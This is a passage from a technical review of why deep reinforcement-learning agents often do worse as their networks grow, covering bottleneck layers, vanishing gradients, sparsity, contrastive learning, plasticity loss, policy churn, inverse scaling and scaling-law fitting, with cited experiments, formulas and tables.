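Pooling raised scores across the tested widths, up to eight times the original, and on the full set of 60 games. Adding a dense layer made the ordinary network worse, but the pooled agent kept its performance. The pooled agents also trained faster because they had fewer weights to update.

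Other measurements point to the dense layers. In the fully enlarged network, many of their units were dormant, producing almost no output for any input, while few encoder units were. Heat maps of the pixels that most affected the output often highlighted irrelevant background. When Sokar and Castro deepened the encoder but kept the enlarged connection, performance rose sharply. The features that the weights receive therefore matter as well as the number of weights.

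The diagnosis identifies where the fault is but doesn't fully explain it. Dormant units and misplaced attention describe a network that has learned badly, and they could be effects of the real cause. The experiments used the library's default settings, so some of the drop might come from a learning rate or batch size suited to the original width. The bottleneck also can't explain the drops in agents that receive joint positions and speeds instead of images, because those agents have no feature maps to flatten.

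### Gradients that fade on the way back

Creus Castanyer and colleagues attribute the lower scores to gradients that become too weak to train the network once its targets start to change. A gradient passes back from the output through the layers, and each layer multiplies it by a matrix. In a simplified network where each layer keeps 70 percent of the gradient, 17 percent is left after five layers and 3 percent after ten. Layers near the input then barely change, even if the network's predictions are badly wrong.

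To separate this effect from the rest of reinforcement learning, the researchers first trained image classifiers. With fixed labels, shallow and deep networks both learned well. The researchers then shuffled the labels at intervals, so the networks repeatedly had to learn new ones. After a shuffle, only the shallow networks recovered, and only partly. Gradients stayed healthy at every network size with fixed labels, but with shuffled labels they shrank as the networks got deeper and wider.

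With PQN on Atari, scores and gradients also collapsed together in the deeper networks. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tried two repairs. The first sends the encoder's output directly to every dense layer, which gives the gradient a short route back from any depth. In a network with five dense blocks, the mean human-normalised score rose from 0.25 when one block had this direct connection to 0.58 when all five did. The second replaces the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, with one called Kron. Common optimisers such as Adam scale each parameter's step separately, while Kron also estimates how the parameters affect one another. Either repair prevented the collapse on its own.

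Together they raised PQN's score in 90 percent of 57 Atari games, with a median gain of 83 percent. PPO improved in 84 percent of games, with a median gain of 31 percent.

Tuning may explain part of the original collapse. Most other remedies tested on the ten games, including weight decay and different activation functions, left the score near the level of random play. But a learning rate of 0.003, twelve times the default, recovered much of the performance. The average score was 0.41 with the higher learning rate and 0.79 with both repairs, excluding Double Dunk, where even the repaired agent did much worse than random. A search over more learning rates might narrow the gap further.

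*Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) found that a large fixed batch lowered PQN's score at every network size. Scores rose, with larger gains for larger networks, when the batch size adapted during training so that the agent could use larger batches late in learning.

The role of changing targets is also less clear in reinforcement learning than in the classifier experiment. The repairs generally helped agents that learned offline from fixed recordings, although bootstrapping can still move the targets when the data is fixed. The problem can therefore occur without changing data, and the repairs may also help for reasons unrelated to change.

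Neither diagnosis explains all the evidence. The bottleneck diagnosis doesn't explain why PQN collapsed when its network became deeper, since adding layers after the first dense one hardly changes the connection from the encoder. PQN's direct connections are particularly hard for it to explain, because they send the full, unpooled encoder output to more layers and still raise the score. The gradient diagnosis doesn't explain why widening a single dense layer lowered Rainbow's score, since that doesn't lengthen the gradient's path. An overlarge connection and a weak gradient are probably separate faults that ordinary enlargement tends to produce together.

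### What the other repairs change

Before these diagnoses, researchers had found several ways to make larger networks work. Sokar and Castro argue that many of these methods act on the same connection.

Gradual pruning starts with a full network and removes the weights closest to zero as training proceeds. Sokar and Castro began pruning after 8 million steps and stopped after 160 million, when 10 percent of the weights remained. Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro had found in 2024 that the gains from pruning increase with the size of the original network. Sokar and Castro's agent did better when they pruned only the enlarged dense part than when they pruned the encoder too. Keeping 10 percent of the weights would leave about 3 million of the 31.7 million in the example above, close to the original 2 million.

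A mixture of experts splits a layer into several smaller networks, the experts, and a learned rule decides how much of each input every expert receives. For Atari, the successful version first cuts the feature maps into 121 tokens, one for each position on the 11 by 11 grid. Each token contains one number from every map. The same weights then process all the tokens, so the connection needs about as many weights as it does with average pooling. An agent with a single expert did nearly as well as one with many, so the gain came mostly from cutting up the maps and sharing weights.

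Sparsity can also help agents that don't learn from images. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) removed random weights once, before training, and never restored them. They used SimBa, an actor-critic design that combines residual blocks with normalisation of both layers and observations. An earlier design, BRO, had used residual blocks, normalisation, weight decay and periodic network resets to make larger critics useful. SimBa omitted the resets and worked at more than 10 million parameters.

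On four difficult dog and humanoid tasks, however, Ma and colleagues found that SimBa's performance fell once the full network grew beyond about 17 million parameters. Networks with randomly removed weights kept improving past that size. At about 109 million parameters, these sparse networks scored up to 40 percent higher than full ones on the hardest tasks. The default network, with 4.5 million parameters, improved a little with light pruning but did much worse with most of its weights removed.

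In one comparison, they made a fully connected SimBa network wider or deeper but removed enough weights to keep the number of trainable weights constant. The larger, sparser network scored higher. More units can therefore help even without more weights, and fully connecting them can hurt. In the fully connected networks, updates for different examples also interfered with each other more. Resetting parameters during training improved the scores of these networks but not those of the large sparse ones, which suggests that the fully connected networks had partly lost their ability to keep learning.

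Creus Castanyer and colleagues instead kept all of SimBa's weights and replaced its usual optimiser with Kron. As the networks grew wider and deeper, agents with the usual optimiser scored worse on four dog and humanoid tasks, while those with Kron scored better. Excess connections can't be the only cause of SimBa's decline if changing the optimiser can reverse it without removing any.

An ordinary critic outputs one number and learns by reducing its squared distance from the target. A critic trained with a classification loss instead divides the range of possible values into bins and predicts a probability for each. Its estimate is the average of the bin values, weighted by their probabilities. If the bins are centred on 0, 2, 4 and so on, a target of 37 can become a probability of one half each for 36 and 38. With squared error, a target that is 1,000 away produces a gradient on the critic's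 output 100 times as large as one that is 10 away. With a classification loss, the gradient on each bin's output has a fixed maximum, so a few extreme targets do less damage.

Farebrother and colleagues reported in 2024 that this change improves large value networks, and Nauman and colleagues also used it in their billion-parameter critics. But it isn't sufficient, because Rainbow already divides returns into 51 bins, and Sokar and Castro's Rainbow agents still got worse when their networks were enlarged.

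### Learning which goals the agent reaches

Contrastive reinforcement learning makes a bigger change to the learning problem by removing bootstrapping. The agent receives a goal, such as a position in a maze, and the critic learns which future states tend to follow an action. One part of the critic turns the current state and action into a list of numbers, and a second part turns a possible goal into another. The critic's score $f(s,a,g)$ is higher when the two lists are closer together.

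Training examples come from the agent's own history. For each state and action in a batch, the critic sees a state that the agent really reached later in that episode, along with states from other episodes. It learns to pick out the real one by reducing

$$-\log \frac{e^{f(s,a,g^+)}}{\sum_j e^{f(s,a,g_j)}}$$

where $g^+$ is the state that the agent reached and the sum covers all the candidates. With four candidates and equal scores, the critic gives the right one a probability of 25 percent, and the loss is 1.39. If the right one scores 2 and the others 0, its probability rises to $e^2/(e^2+3)$, or 71 percent, and the loss falls to 0.34. The actor then learns to choose actions that score highly for the commanded goal.

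A contrastive agent's critic learns from examples whose correct answers come from recorded data, so an error in its estimates can't become part of its next target. The data still change as the agent improves. If bootstrapping causes much of the trouble with large networks, contrastive agents should have less trouble as their networks grow.

Wang and Bortkiewicz added layers to the actor and critic networks together on ten simulated tasks, using residual connections, normalisation and a smooth activation function called Swish. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal.

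| Task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm pushes an object, easy version | 308 | 762 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 61 | 441 |
| Humanoid walks to a goal | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid in a U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |

The improvement often came in jumps, at around 8 layers in the large maze and 64 in the humanoid's U-shaped one. A humanoid with 4 layers threw itself towards the goal, while one with 16 could walk there upright. With 256 layers, it learned to vault over the maze wall, which counts as success in this task whether or not it would be safe for a robot. Performance in the U-shaped maze was still improving at 1,024 layers. At that depth, the actor's loss exploded early in training, so the researchers limited the actor to 512 layers and used 1,024 only in the critic. Training took 134 hours, compared with 3 hours for the four-layer agent.

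Adding depth was also more efficient than adding width. In three tasks where the researchers compared the two, an agent with 8 layers of 256 units did better than one with 4 layers of 2,048 units. Larger batches made little difference to shallow networks but helped deep ones.

SAC and TD3, a close relative of DDPG, gained nothing from more than four layers on these tasks, and sometimes lost performance. Both use bootstrapping, so the comparison supports the idea that bootstrapping makes depth harder to use. In the two humanoid mazes, the 64-layer contrastive agent did not outperform a shallow SAC agent, even though the contrastive algorithm scales better with depth.

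A deeper agent might score higher because it learns more from the same data or because it collects better data. To separate these explanations, Wang and Bortkiewicz had one agent collect all the data and trained both a deep and a shallow learner on it. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collecting agent was deep, but both did poorly when it was shallow. Extra depth therefore improved learning, but only when the data covered enough of the environment.

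In offline training on fixed recordings, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply lowered the contrastive agent's score on two of three tasks and raised it slightly on the third. These agents had neither bootstrapped targets nor changing data, so removing both doesn't guarantee that a deeper network will do better. It may also matter that an offline agent can't test the actions its critic overrates.

Contrastive learning remains the usual baseline for studying how network depth affects goal-reaching agents. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its new method with contrastive learning because that was the main self-supervised algorithm known to improve consistently as networks get deeper.

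### Prediction and many tasks

An agent that bootstraps can still learn some of its features from recorded outcomes. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) studied MR.Q, which adds an encoder to TD3. The encoder learns to predict the next reward, whether the episode will end, and its own encoding of the next state. MR.Q uses these predictions only to train the encoder, not to plan ahead.

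A preliminary test compared four network sizes for PPO on two simulated bodies, a running cheetah and a humanoid. Ordinary PPO barely improved with size on the humanoid, and some of its larger networks did worse on the cheetah. Adding predictive objectives raised the score at every size and made it less sensitive to network size. One suggested explanation is that rewards alone give a large network too little information to organise its features well.

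They then trained single agents on up to 200 tasks at once, ranging from robot control to arcade games, and compared MR.Q with Newt, an agent that learns a model of the environment and plans with it. MR.Q improved steadily as its network grew, while Newt gained less from a larger network. On the 200-task run, MR.Q learned faster at first, with a normalised score of 0.11 to Newt's 0.08 after 2 million steps, but the two finished at a similar level. On 28 tasks new to both, MR.Q scored 0.62 and Newt 0.55 after 200,000 steps of practice on each task.

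The multitask results are weaker evidence than the PPO test that prediction helps networks scale. Newt also learns by predicting rewards and future states, so prediction can't explain why MR.Q scaled better than Newt. Removing the encoder from MR.Q leaves plain TD3, which did worse than MR.Q in three of four groups of tasks but matched or beat Newt in all four. Planning, or the difficulty of training Newt's many parts together, may have hurt Newt's performance.

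A large network may also be more useful when its tasks are varied, because it has more to learn. In Nauman and colleagues' experiments, for instance, critics kept improving up to a larger size when trained on many tasks than when trained on one. Their agents differed from MR.Q in both the critic's loss and the form of regularisation, so no single design choice seems to account for successful multitask scaling.

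### Whether a repairable failure is a failure of scale

Because so many repairs work, one could argue that size itself was not the problem. On this view, the enlarged networks had a design fault, such as an oversized connection or a path that weakened gradients, and researchers blamed size because that was the setting they had changed. Average pooling seems to be a good example, since this one simple change makes a wider Rainbow network useful.

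Pooling, however, repairs the network by greatly shrinking the part that grew most. In the worked example, the pooled network's connection has 262,144 weights, fewer than the 2 million in the original small network, so the repair can't show that 32 million weights there would be harmless. Ma and colleagues' comparison at a constant number of trainable weights is better evidence that larger networks can be useful, but it also shows that filling in their missing connections can be harmful.

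Several repairs help large networks more than small ones. The gains from pruning grow with the size of the original network, and heavy random sparsity helps SimBa at 109 million parameters but hurts it at 4.5 million. If size played no part in these failures, the repairs would help small and large networks about equally, so the design and the size cause the failures together. A design that works at one size and fails at another has a problem with scale, even if a different design doesn't. Otherwise no failure could count as one of scale, because someone might always find a repair later.

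The argument holds better for some parts of an agent than for others. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* enlarged MR.Q's encoder, critic and actor separately, making each up to five times as wide and deep. It tested six designs on two difficult control tasks, a running dog and a running humanoid. With normalisation, residual connections and a smoother activation function, the encoder kept improving at the largest size without having any weights removed, which suggests that its earlier failures were faults of design.

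The critic was harder to fix, because with all its weights in place it got worse at large sizes even in the most advanced design. It also needed sparse connections, and did best when training repeatedly removed weak connections and grew new ones elsewhere. The actor did best with fixed random sparsity, because changing its connections made training unstable. When all three parts were enlarged, to 362 million parameters in total, the original agent failed completely. Residual connections prevented this failure, and training each part in a way that suited it improved the score further.

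Standard networks that learn by bootstrapping therefore score lower as they grow, at least beyond a size that depends on the design. Better designs have raised that size from a few million parameters to hundreds of millions in some agents, and Nauman and colleagues' multitask critics show that bootstrapping doesn't impose a fixed limit. But SimBa seemed to have solved the problem until researchers enlarged it past 17 million parameters, so success at one size is weak evidence that a network ten times larger will also succeed.

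## Losing the ability to keep learning

Plasticity is a network's ability to fit new targets after earlier training, and a network can lose it after learning well for a while. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a freshly initialised one. For example, suppose a new network reaches 5,000 points in a game after 20 million frames. If a network with the same architecture that has already spent a long time on other games reaches only 2,000 points in the same number of frames, it has lost plasticity.

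Image classifiers and language models can lose plasticity too. Reinforcement learners are especially prone to this loss because their data change as their policy improves, even if the environment stays the same.

### Forgetting, small networks and early experience

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old skills, and it can happen without a loss of plasticity, the ability to keep learning. An agent that forgets each game when it moves to the next still has its plasticity if it relearns the game as quickly as it did the first time. An agent can also lose plasticity without forgetting, so that it remembers every old game but can't learn a new one.

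A network that has lost plasticity may end up with the same score as one that is too small and has performed badly from the start. A fresh copy would do better only in the first case.

Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues described primacy bias in 2022. An agent with this bias overfits to its early training experience and can't adjust to later experience. The term refers to a cause, whereas plasticity loss is a result that can have several causes. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abbas, Zhao and colleagues suggest that both are instances of one underlying problem.

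### Three ways to measure it

The most direct measure is how well a network learns a held-out task. Researchers copy the network at several points in training, train each copy on the same new task for the same number of steps, and then discard the copies. For language models, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, recorded the area under the error curve during this test, which is smaller if the network learns faster. The percentage change since the first test is

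$$100\left(\frac{\text{AUC}_k}{\text{AUC}_1} - 1\right)$$

where $\text{AUC}_k$ is the area in test $k$. If the area rises from 200 to 210, the result is 5 percent worse.

For game-playing agents, the held-out task is often to imitate the outputs of a randomly initialised network. That task may need different features than the game does, so an agent could fail at one and still manage the other. Earlier training can also help with the held-out task and so hide a loss in the ability to learn. For example, the language models learned Vietnamese better right after training on English than right after training on Japanese.

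A second measure counts dormant neurons, the units that produce almost no output. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives each unit in a layer of $N$ units the score

$$s_i = \frac{\bar{h}_i}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bar{h}_k}$$

where $\bar{h}_i$ is the unit's average absolute output over a set of inputs. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a small threshold. If four units have average outputs of 3.9, 0.02, 4.06 and 4.02, the layer's average is 3 and the second unit scores 0.007, so it is dormant at a threshold of 0.01. In DQN agents on Atari, the share of dormant units rose steadily throughout training.

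The count of dormant units depends on the inputs and the threshold, as *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. It also misses units stuck at a high output. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) found almost no dormant units in agents controlling a simulated cheetah, even though large shifts in the observations had saturated many units. A saturated unit's output stays near its maximum or minimum, so it hardly responds to its input and learns very slowly.

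The third measure, effective rank, estimates how many different features a layer provides. Researchers record the layer's outputs for many inputs in a matrix and compute its singular values $\sigma_k$, which show how strongly the outputs vary in each independent direction. With $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_j \sigma_j$, the effective rank is

$$\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\right)$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If the largest accounts for 97 percent of their sum and the other three for 1 percent each, the effective rank is about 1.2, so most of the layer's units are nearly redundant.

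A low feature rank isn't always a fault, because a simple task may need only a few features. *Reset & Distill* (2024) cites earlier work in which rank correlated with plasticity loss for some reward functions but not for others.

### How a network stops learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) observe in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that only a standard learner's weights change during training. The small, random weights of a new network must therefore have useful properties that training removes. When the targets change, the network has to start learning the new ones from weights that suited the old ones.

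Those weights tend to be larger. In a layer with normalisation, multiplying all the incoming weights by ten doesn't change the output, so only their direction matters. An update of length 0.1 can turn a weight vector of length 1 by about 6 degrees, but a weight vector of length 10 by only about 0.6 degrees. Larger weights can also slow learning in networks without normalisation, because they can make the error much more sensitive to some changes in the weights than to others.

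Units can also die, which means they output zero for every observation. This can happen to the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The gradient on a dead unit's incoming weights is zero, so those weights stop changing. Dohare and colleagues trained a network on 800 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels shuffled differently, and up to 25 percent of its units died.

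The remaining units may become more alike. Gradient-based training tends to find solutions with a low effective rank, and each solution is the starting point for the next task. The rank can then keep falling, which leaves the network with fewer distinct features to use in later learning.

Churn is an unintended change in a network's outputs for inputs outside the current training batch. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, measure it as

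$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} d\big(f_{\text{after}}(x), f_{\text{before}}(x)\big)$$

where $B$ is a set of inputs outside the batch, $f$ is the network's output before and after one update, and $d$ is the distance between the two outputs. Earlier researchers had found that a single Double DQN update changed the preferred action in about 10 percent of the states in the replay buffer.

In an actor-critic agent, churn in the two networks can build up:

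1. An update to the critic also changes its values for states outside the batch.
2. The actor learns from those values, so its next update can go in the wrong direction.
3. That update also changes the actor's choices in other states.
4. The critic's next targets depend on those choices, so they shift as well.

Churn is larger when the values of different states depend on more of the same parameters. This is the overlap measured by $K_{ij}$ in the analysis of divergence. Tang and Berseth argue that reducing churn keeps the matrix of these overlaps from losing rank, and so helps preserve plasticity.

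### Playing Atari games in rotation

Abbas and colleagues trained Rainbow on a repeating sequence of Atari games. The agent played each game for 20 million frames, then moved to the next with the same weights and replay buffer. Some runs lasted 2 billion frames and took 50 days.

On a sequence of five games, Rainbow usually did well on its first visit to a game, then learned more slowly and finished lower on later visits, until it eventually stopped improving. The researchers compared it with a hypothetical agent that forgets everything at each switch and so repeats its first-visit result every time. Rainbow did worse than this agent, so forgetting can't explain the whole decline.

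When Rainbow trained on a repeating sequence of ten games, its weights changed only 20 percent as much during its tenth visit to Alien as during its first, although its training error had grown. For an agent that played only Alien, the figure was 75 percent, and its error had fallen. In the agent that switched games, the gradients had shrunk almost to zero, and fewer than 1 percent of the units were producing any output. The loss of activity was in the dense layers, not the convolutional ones.

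The researchers then replaced each ReLU unit with a pair, one receiving the original input and the other its negative. One of the two is active unless the input is exactly zero. With this change, the agent matched or beat its first-visit score on later visits in all five games. The change restored plasticity, but the agent still forgot each game between visits.

The network with paired units kept its plasticity even in a version with about half the parameters of the original. So although pairing units doubles a layer's outputs and can make the network larger, the number of parameters mattered less than whether the units stayed active.

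Plasticity loss also depended on how much the task changed. When the agent rotated through variants of one game, its scores deteriorated in Breakout, where some variants let the player steer or catch the ball, but not in Freeway or most variants of Space Invaders. Each result came from only five runs, and Abbas and colleagues present the results as showing that the failure can occur, not that it always will.

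### PPO agents that collapse

An agent can lose plasticity without any change of task. Dohare and colleagues used PPO to train a simulated four-legged "ant" to run forwards. With constant friction between its feet and the floor, performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode, and it hadn't recovered by 50 million. Most of the network's units had gone dormant, the rank of its features had fallen, and its weights had kept growing.

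Continual backpropagation, a proposed remedy, resets a tiny fraction of the network's units as training proceeds, choosing the least useful ones. A unit's usefulness depends on the size of its output and of its outgoing weights. Each reset unit gets random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so at first it has no effect on the network's output. In one image-recognition experiment, this replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates. With continual backpropagation and a small penalty on large weights, the simulated ant kept improving throughout the 50 million steps.

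In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) examined how PPO collapses. They trained agents on six Atari games and four simulated bodies, testing each body with two kinds of network unit, for a total of eight control settings. The rank of the actor's features fell in five of the six games and seven of the eight control settings. Performance collapsed in three of the games and with three of the four bodies.

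In a fully collapsed actor, every unit in the last hidden layer was dead. The output depended only on a constant term, so the agent chose its actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every state. The critic's rank could still be high when the actor failed, so the critic wasn't causing the collapse. Copies of the actor also became worse at fitting new targets, with a sharp drop around the time the actor's rank collapsed.

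PPO is supposed to prevent sudden changes in policy. If the limit is 20 percent, an action's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6 before that example stops pushing it up, but other examples can still do so. When features collapse, different states look nearly the same to the actor, so an update for one state changes the action probabilities in others, and the limit fails when it is most needed. Moalla and colleagues reduced the collapse by penalising changes in the inputs to the last layer's units, which supports their view that deteriorating features are part of the cause.

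### What later experiments have added

Later work casts doubt on diagnosing plasticity loss from a network's internal state. In the language models, neither weight size nor the number of dormant units reliably tracked the decline in learning. The 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse at learning Vietnamese without a rise in dormant units. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank for twelve training cycles after learning had begun to deteriorate. The cause of plasticity loss is still unknown, according to *AltNet*.

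In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) found that unstable temporal-difference learning did more damage than a gradual loss of plasticity in the hardest noisy settings. They trained SAC on three control tasks and added random noise to its observations and actions. Methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder tasks, and helped more as the observations became noisier. Plasticity loss was greatest early in training, and noise could speed it up on harder tasks or slow it down on easier ones.

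The remedies don't always combine well either. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that resetting the network worked better alone than with layer normalisation at every level of observation noise they tested. Although normalisation often helps agents use larger networks, one form of it improved early learning but worsened the later loss of plasticity in Dohare and colleagues' digit experiment.

### Wider and deeper agents

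A larger network has more units, so it might take longer to run out of useful ones. Dohare and colleagues tested this on 150 of the shuffled-digit tasks, using networks with 100, 1,000 or 10,000 units per layer and a well-chosen learning rate for each. The smallest networks lost the most plasticity, but even the largest lost some.

Tang and Berseth widened or deepened PPO's actor and critic by factors of 2 to 16, starting from two layers of 256 units. At the usual learning rate, performance got much worse as the networks grew. Dividing the learning rate by the square root of the enlargement factor reduced this decline. Policy churn increased with network size.

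They then added a penalty on churn. At each update, the agent draws a second batch of states, and the penalty discourages changes in its policy on those states. The table shows average returns after 10 million steps with the lower learning rates.

| Network | Ant | Humanoid | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default size | 2,238 | 1,620 | 3,317 |
| 4 times wider | 3,014 | 2,998 | 3,795 |
| 4 times wider, churn penalty | 4,917 | 4,831 | 4,668 |
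| 4 times deeper | 2,778 | 3,489 | 2,846 |
| 4 times deeper, churn penalty | 3,760 | 4,091 | 3,243 |

Most of the larger networks scored higher than the default-sized one even without the penalty, so a larger agent can have more churn and still get a better score. The penalty raised scores further, so churn was probably lowering the larger networks' scores. But the table has no default-sized network with the penalty, so it can't show whether the penalty helps large networks more than small ones.

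Feature rank can also fall as networks grow. Ma and colleagues measured it in the critic of a SAC agent learning to make a humanoid run. Enlarging the fully connected SimBa networks from 4.5 million to 109 million parameters markedly reduced the rank, even though the larger critic had more units. Removing more of the weights before training brought the rank back up.

*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* found signs of reduced plasticity in large agents trained on 10 robot-arm tasks, but agents of similar size trained on 50 tasks stayed adaptable. A large network may need varied training to keep more of its units useful. However, the agents trained on 50 tasks also had five times as much total experience, though the amount per task was the same.

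### Networks that start small

An agent might avoid some plasticity loss by adding capacity as it learns. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) lists growing networks among the remedies, along with larger and more robust designs. Data from an untrained agent are often simple, so a small network may be enough at first. Connections added later haven't yet adapted to old targets.

Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroplastic Expansion in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with TD3 on a simulated cheetah. They compared ordinary networks, enlarged up to 3.5 times, with networks that started at 20 percent of full size and grew to match them. Even the networks that grew by adding connections at random performed better than the fixed-size ones, especially at larger sizes, and kept more units active.

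The full method adds the connections with the largest gradients and removes dormant units to make room for new connections. This worked better than random growth but made the agent unstable late in training. A simulated body that had learned to run could lose its balance again. The researchers dealt with this by having the agent revisit older experience.

The higher scores are better evidence for the method than the larger share of active units. Removing dormant units automatically raises that share, and recently added units have had less time to become dormant. A held-out task would show more directly whether the grown network learns better than one that started at full size.

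### Language models only delay the loss

The clearest evidence on when the loss begins comes from language models, which learn to predict text from recorded data. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained models of eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the tables that represent words. The models cycled through eight languages, with 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of new text each time. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which wasn't one of the eight.

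Every model eventually became worse at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, while the 83-million-parameter model didn't until after the seventh. The largest first improved by more than 1.5 percent, because learning the other languages helped. The researchers summarised the start of the decline with

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\, P^{0.8269}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the loss becomes measurable. For 5 million parameters, $T$ is between 4 and 5 blocks, and for 314 million it is about 138. A model with 63 times as many parameters therefore lasts about 31 times as long. Doubling the size delays the loss by a factor of 1.77.

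Models can also lose plasticity without abrupt switches between languages. The three smallest models tested on a constant mixture of all eight lost it, and the larger ones again lasted longer.

The learning rate might explain part of the delay. The best rate was 0.003 for the smallest model and 0.001 for the largest, so the larger models also took smaller steps. Using each model's best rate is a reasonable way to compare well-tuned models, but it doesn't separate the effect of capacity from that of smaller updates. The formula also can't predict when a reinforcement learner will lose plasticity, because a language model's data, unlike a reinforcement learner's, don't depend on its behaviour.

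### Plateaus in agents that can still learn

PPO agents often stop improving well below the best possible score. In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) attribute some of these plateaus to overly large policy updates rather than to plasticity loss, the more obvious explanation. PPO gathers a batch of experience from many copies of the environment, makes several passes over it to improve the policy, then gathers a new batch. Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of which changes would help. If the policy moves too far on each batch, it keeps overshooting a good solution instead of settling on it.

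The researchers tested this on a task with 512 simulated robot bodies. They controlled the size of each policy change by pulling the policy more or less strongly towards an average of its recent versions. With a weak pull, performance levelled off early, even though the gradients stayed large and the policy kept changing a lot. In the Rainbow agents in the Atari rotation, by contrast, the gradients had nearly vanished.

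When Beukman and colleagues strengthened the pull in an agent that had already levelled off, it immediately resumed improving and caught up with agents trained with the strong pull throughout. The stalled network had evidently kept its ability to learn. Weakening the pull in a successful agent lowered its performance to the lower plateau. Changing the learning rate didn't make up for overly large policy changes.

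Gathering more data before each policy change also helps, because it reduces the noise and makes the policy change less per step of experience. In Kinetix, where agents solve randomly generated physics puzzles, the standard setup stopped improving in under 10 billion steps and then got worse. With 512 times as many copies of the environment, more than a million in total, performance kept rising up to a trillion steps. If the samples were independent, averaging over 512 times as many would reduce the noise by a factor of about 23.

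This explanation doesn't cover every collapse. A dead actor that chooses the same random actions everywhere isn't overshooting a good solution. Moalla and colleagues showed directly that their actors had become worse at fitting new targets. Beukman and colleagues studied only tasks with frequent rewards, and when rewards are rare, agents may stall because they don't explore enough.

Making more passes over each batch accelerated the collapse in Moalla and colleagues' experiments and could cause a plateau in Beukman and colleagues'. More passes train the network harder on old data, but they also move the policy further on each batch, so a drop in score after this change fits either explanation. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by making the policy changes smaller in a stalled agent and testing a copy of its network on a held-out task. If the agent recovers and the copy learns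 normally, plasticity loss didn't cause the stall.

### Whether capacity worsens, delays or hides the loss

Extra capacity delays plasticity loss in the digit classifiers and the language models, but there is no good reason to expect it to prevent the loss. In reinforcement learners, the usual ways of enlarging a network can make the symptoms worse. Policy churn rose in the larger PPO networks, and feature rank fell in the larger SimBa critics. These symptoms don't reliably track plasticity, so they are weaker evidence of its loss than a held-out test would be.

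Plasticity loss can also be harder to detect in a larger network, which may score higher despite more churn or may not begin to decline before the experiment ends. A fair test would tune agents of several sizes, train them well past the usual stopping point, and regularly compare how well copies of their networks and freshly initialized ones learn a held-out task. None of the reinforcement-learning experiments here did all of this, so it is uncertain whether larger agents lose plasticity earlier or later than smaller ones.

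## Larger agents that play worse

A larger agent can keep learning to the end of training and still play worse than a smaller one. In inverse scaling, performance falls as model size or training compute rises. Most research on it concerns language models. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest that produced eleven sets of test questions on which larger language models did worse.

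Some of these declines reversed at larger sizes. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested models of up to 540 billion parameters on the same eleven tasks, and performance still declined on only four. Researchers who stop at too small a size can therefore mistake a dip for a lasting trend. Training data may also explain some declines. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found smaller models ahead in a minority of comparisons between models that process images and text, but larger models typically also train on more data, and the mix of that data could hurt some skills.

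Two other patterns look like inverse scaling. The first is a performance ceiling, where scores level off because the task allows nothing better. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes on Connect Four, and the ratings of the largest stopped rising within 10 points of a program that plays perfectly. On that scale, a lead of 400 points means winning about 91 percent of the time. The second pattern is failed training, as when PQN's score collapsed after researchers added layers and recovered once they repaired the network. Failed training isn't always easy to distinguish from inverse scaling, because a slightly wrong learning rate can produce a mild decline that looks just like it.

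### Fitting a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs and use to predict larger ones. Most are power laws, such as

$$M^* = a\,C^{d}$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $M^*$ is the best model size for that compute, and $a$ and $d$ are constants estimated from the data. If $d$ is 0.5, then 100 times the compute calls for a model 10 times as large. On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope $d$.

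To find the best model size for a given compute budget, researchers train models of several sizes, each until it uses up the budget. Small models train on many frames but have too little capacity, while large ones use up the budget after fewer frames. Performance therefore tends to rise with size and then fall, and the peak of a curve fitted to the results gives $M^*$. The larger models might perform better if they trained on as many frames as the smaller ones, so the fall beyond the peak isn't in itself inverse scaling. Repeating the procedure at several budgets gives the points for fitting the power law.

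### Smooth gains in earlier studies

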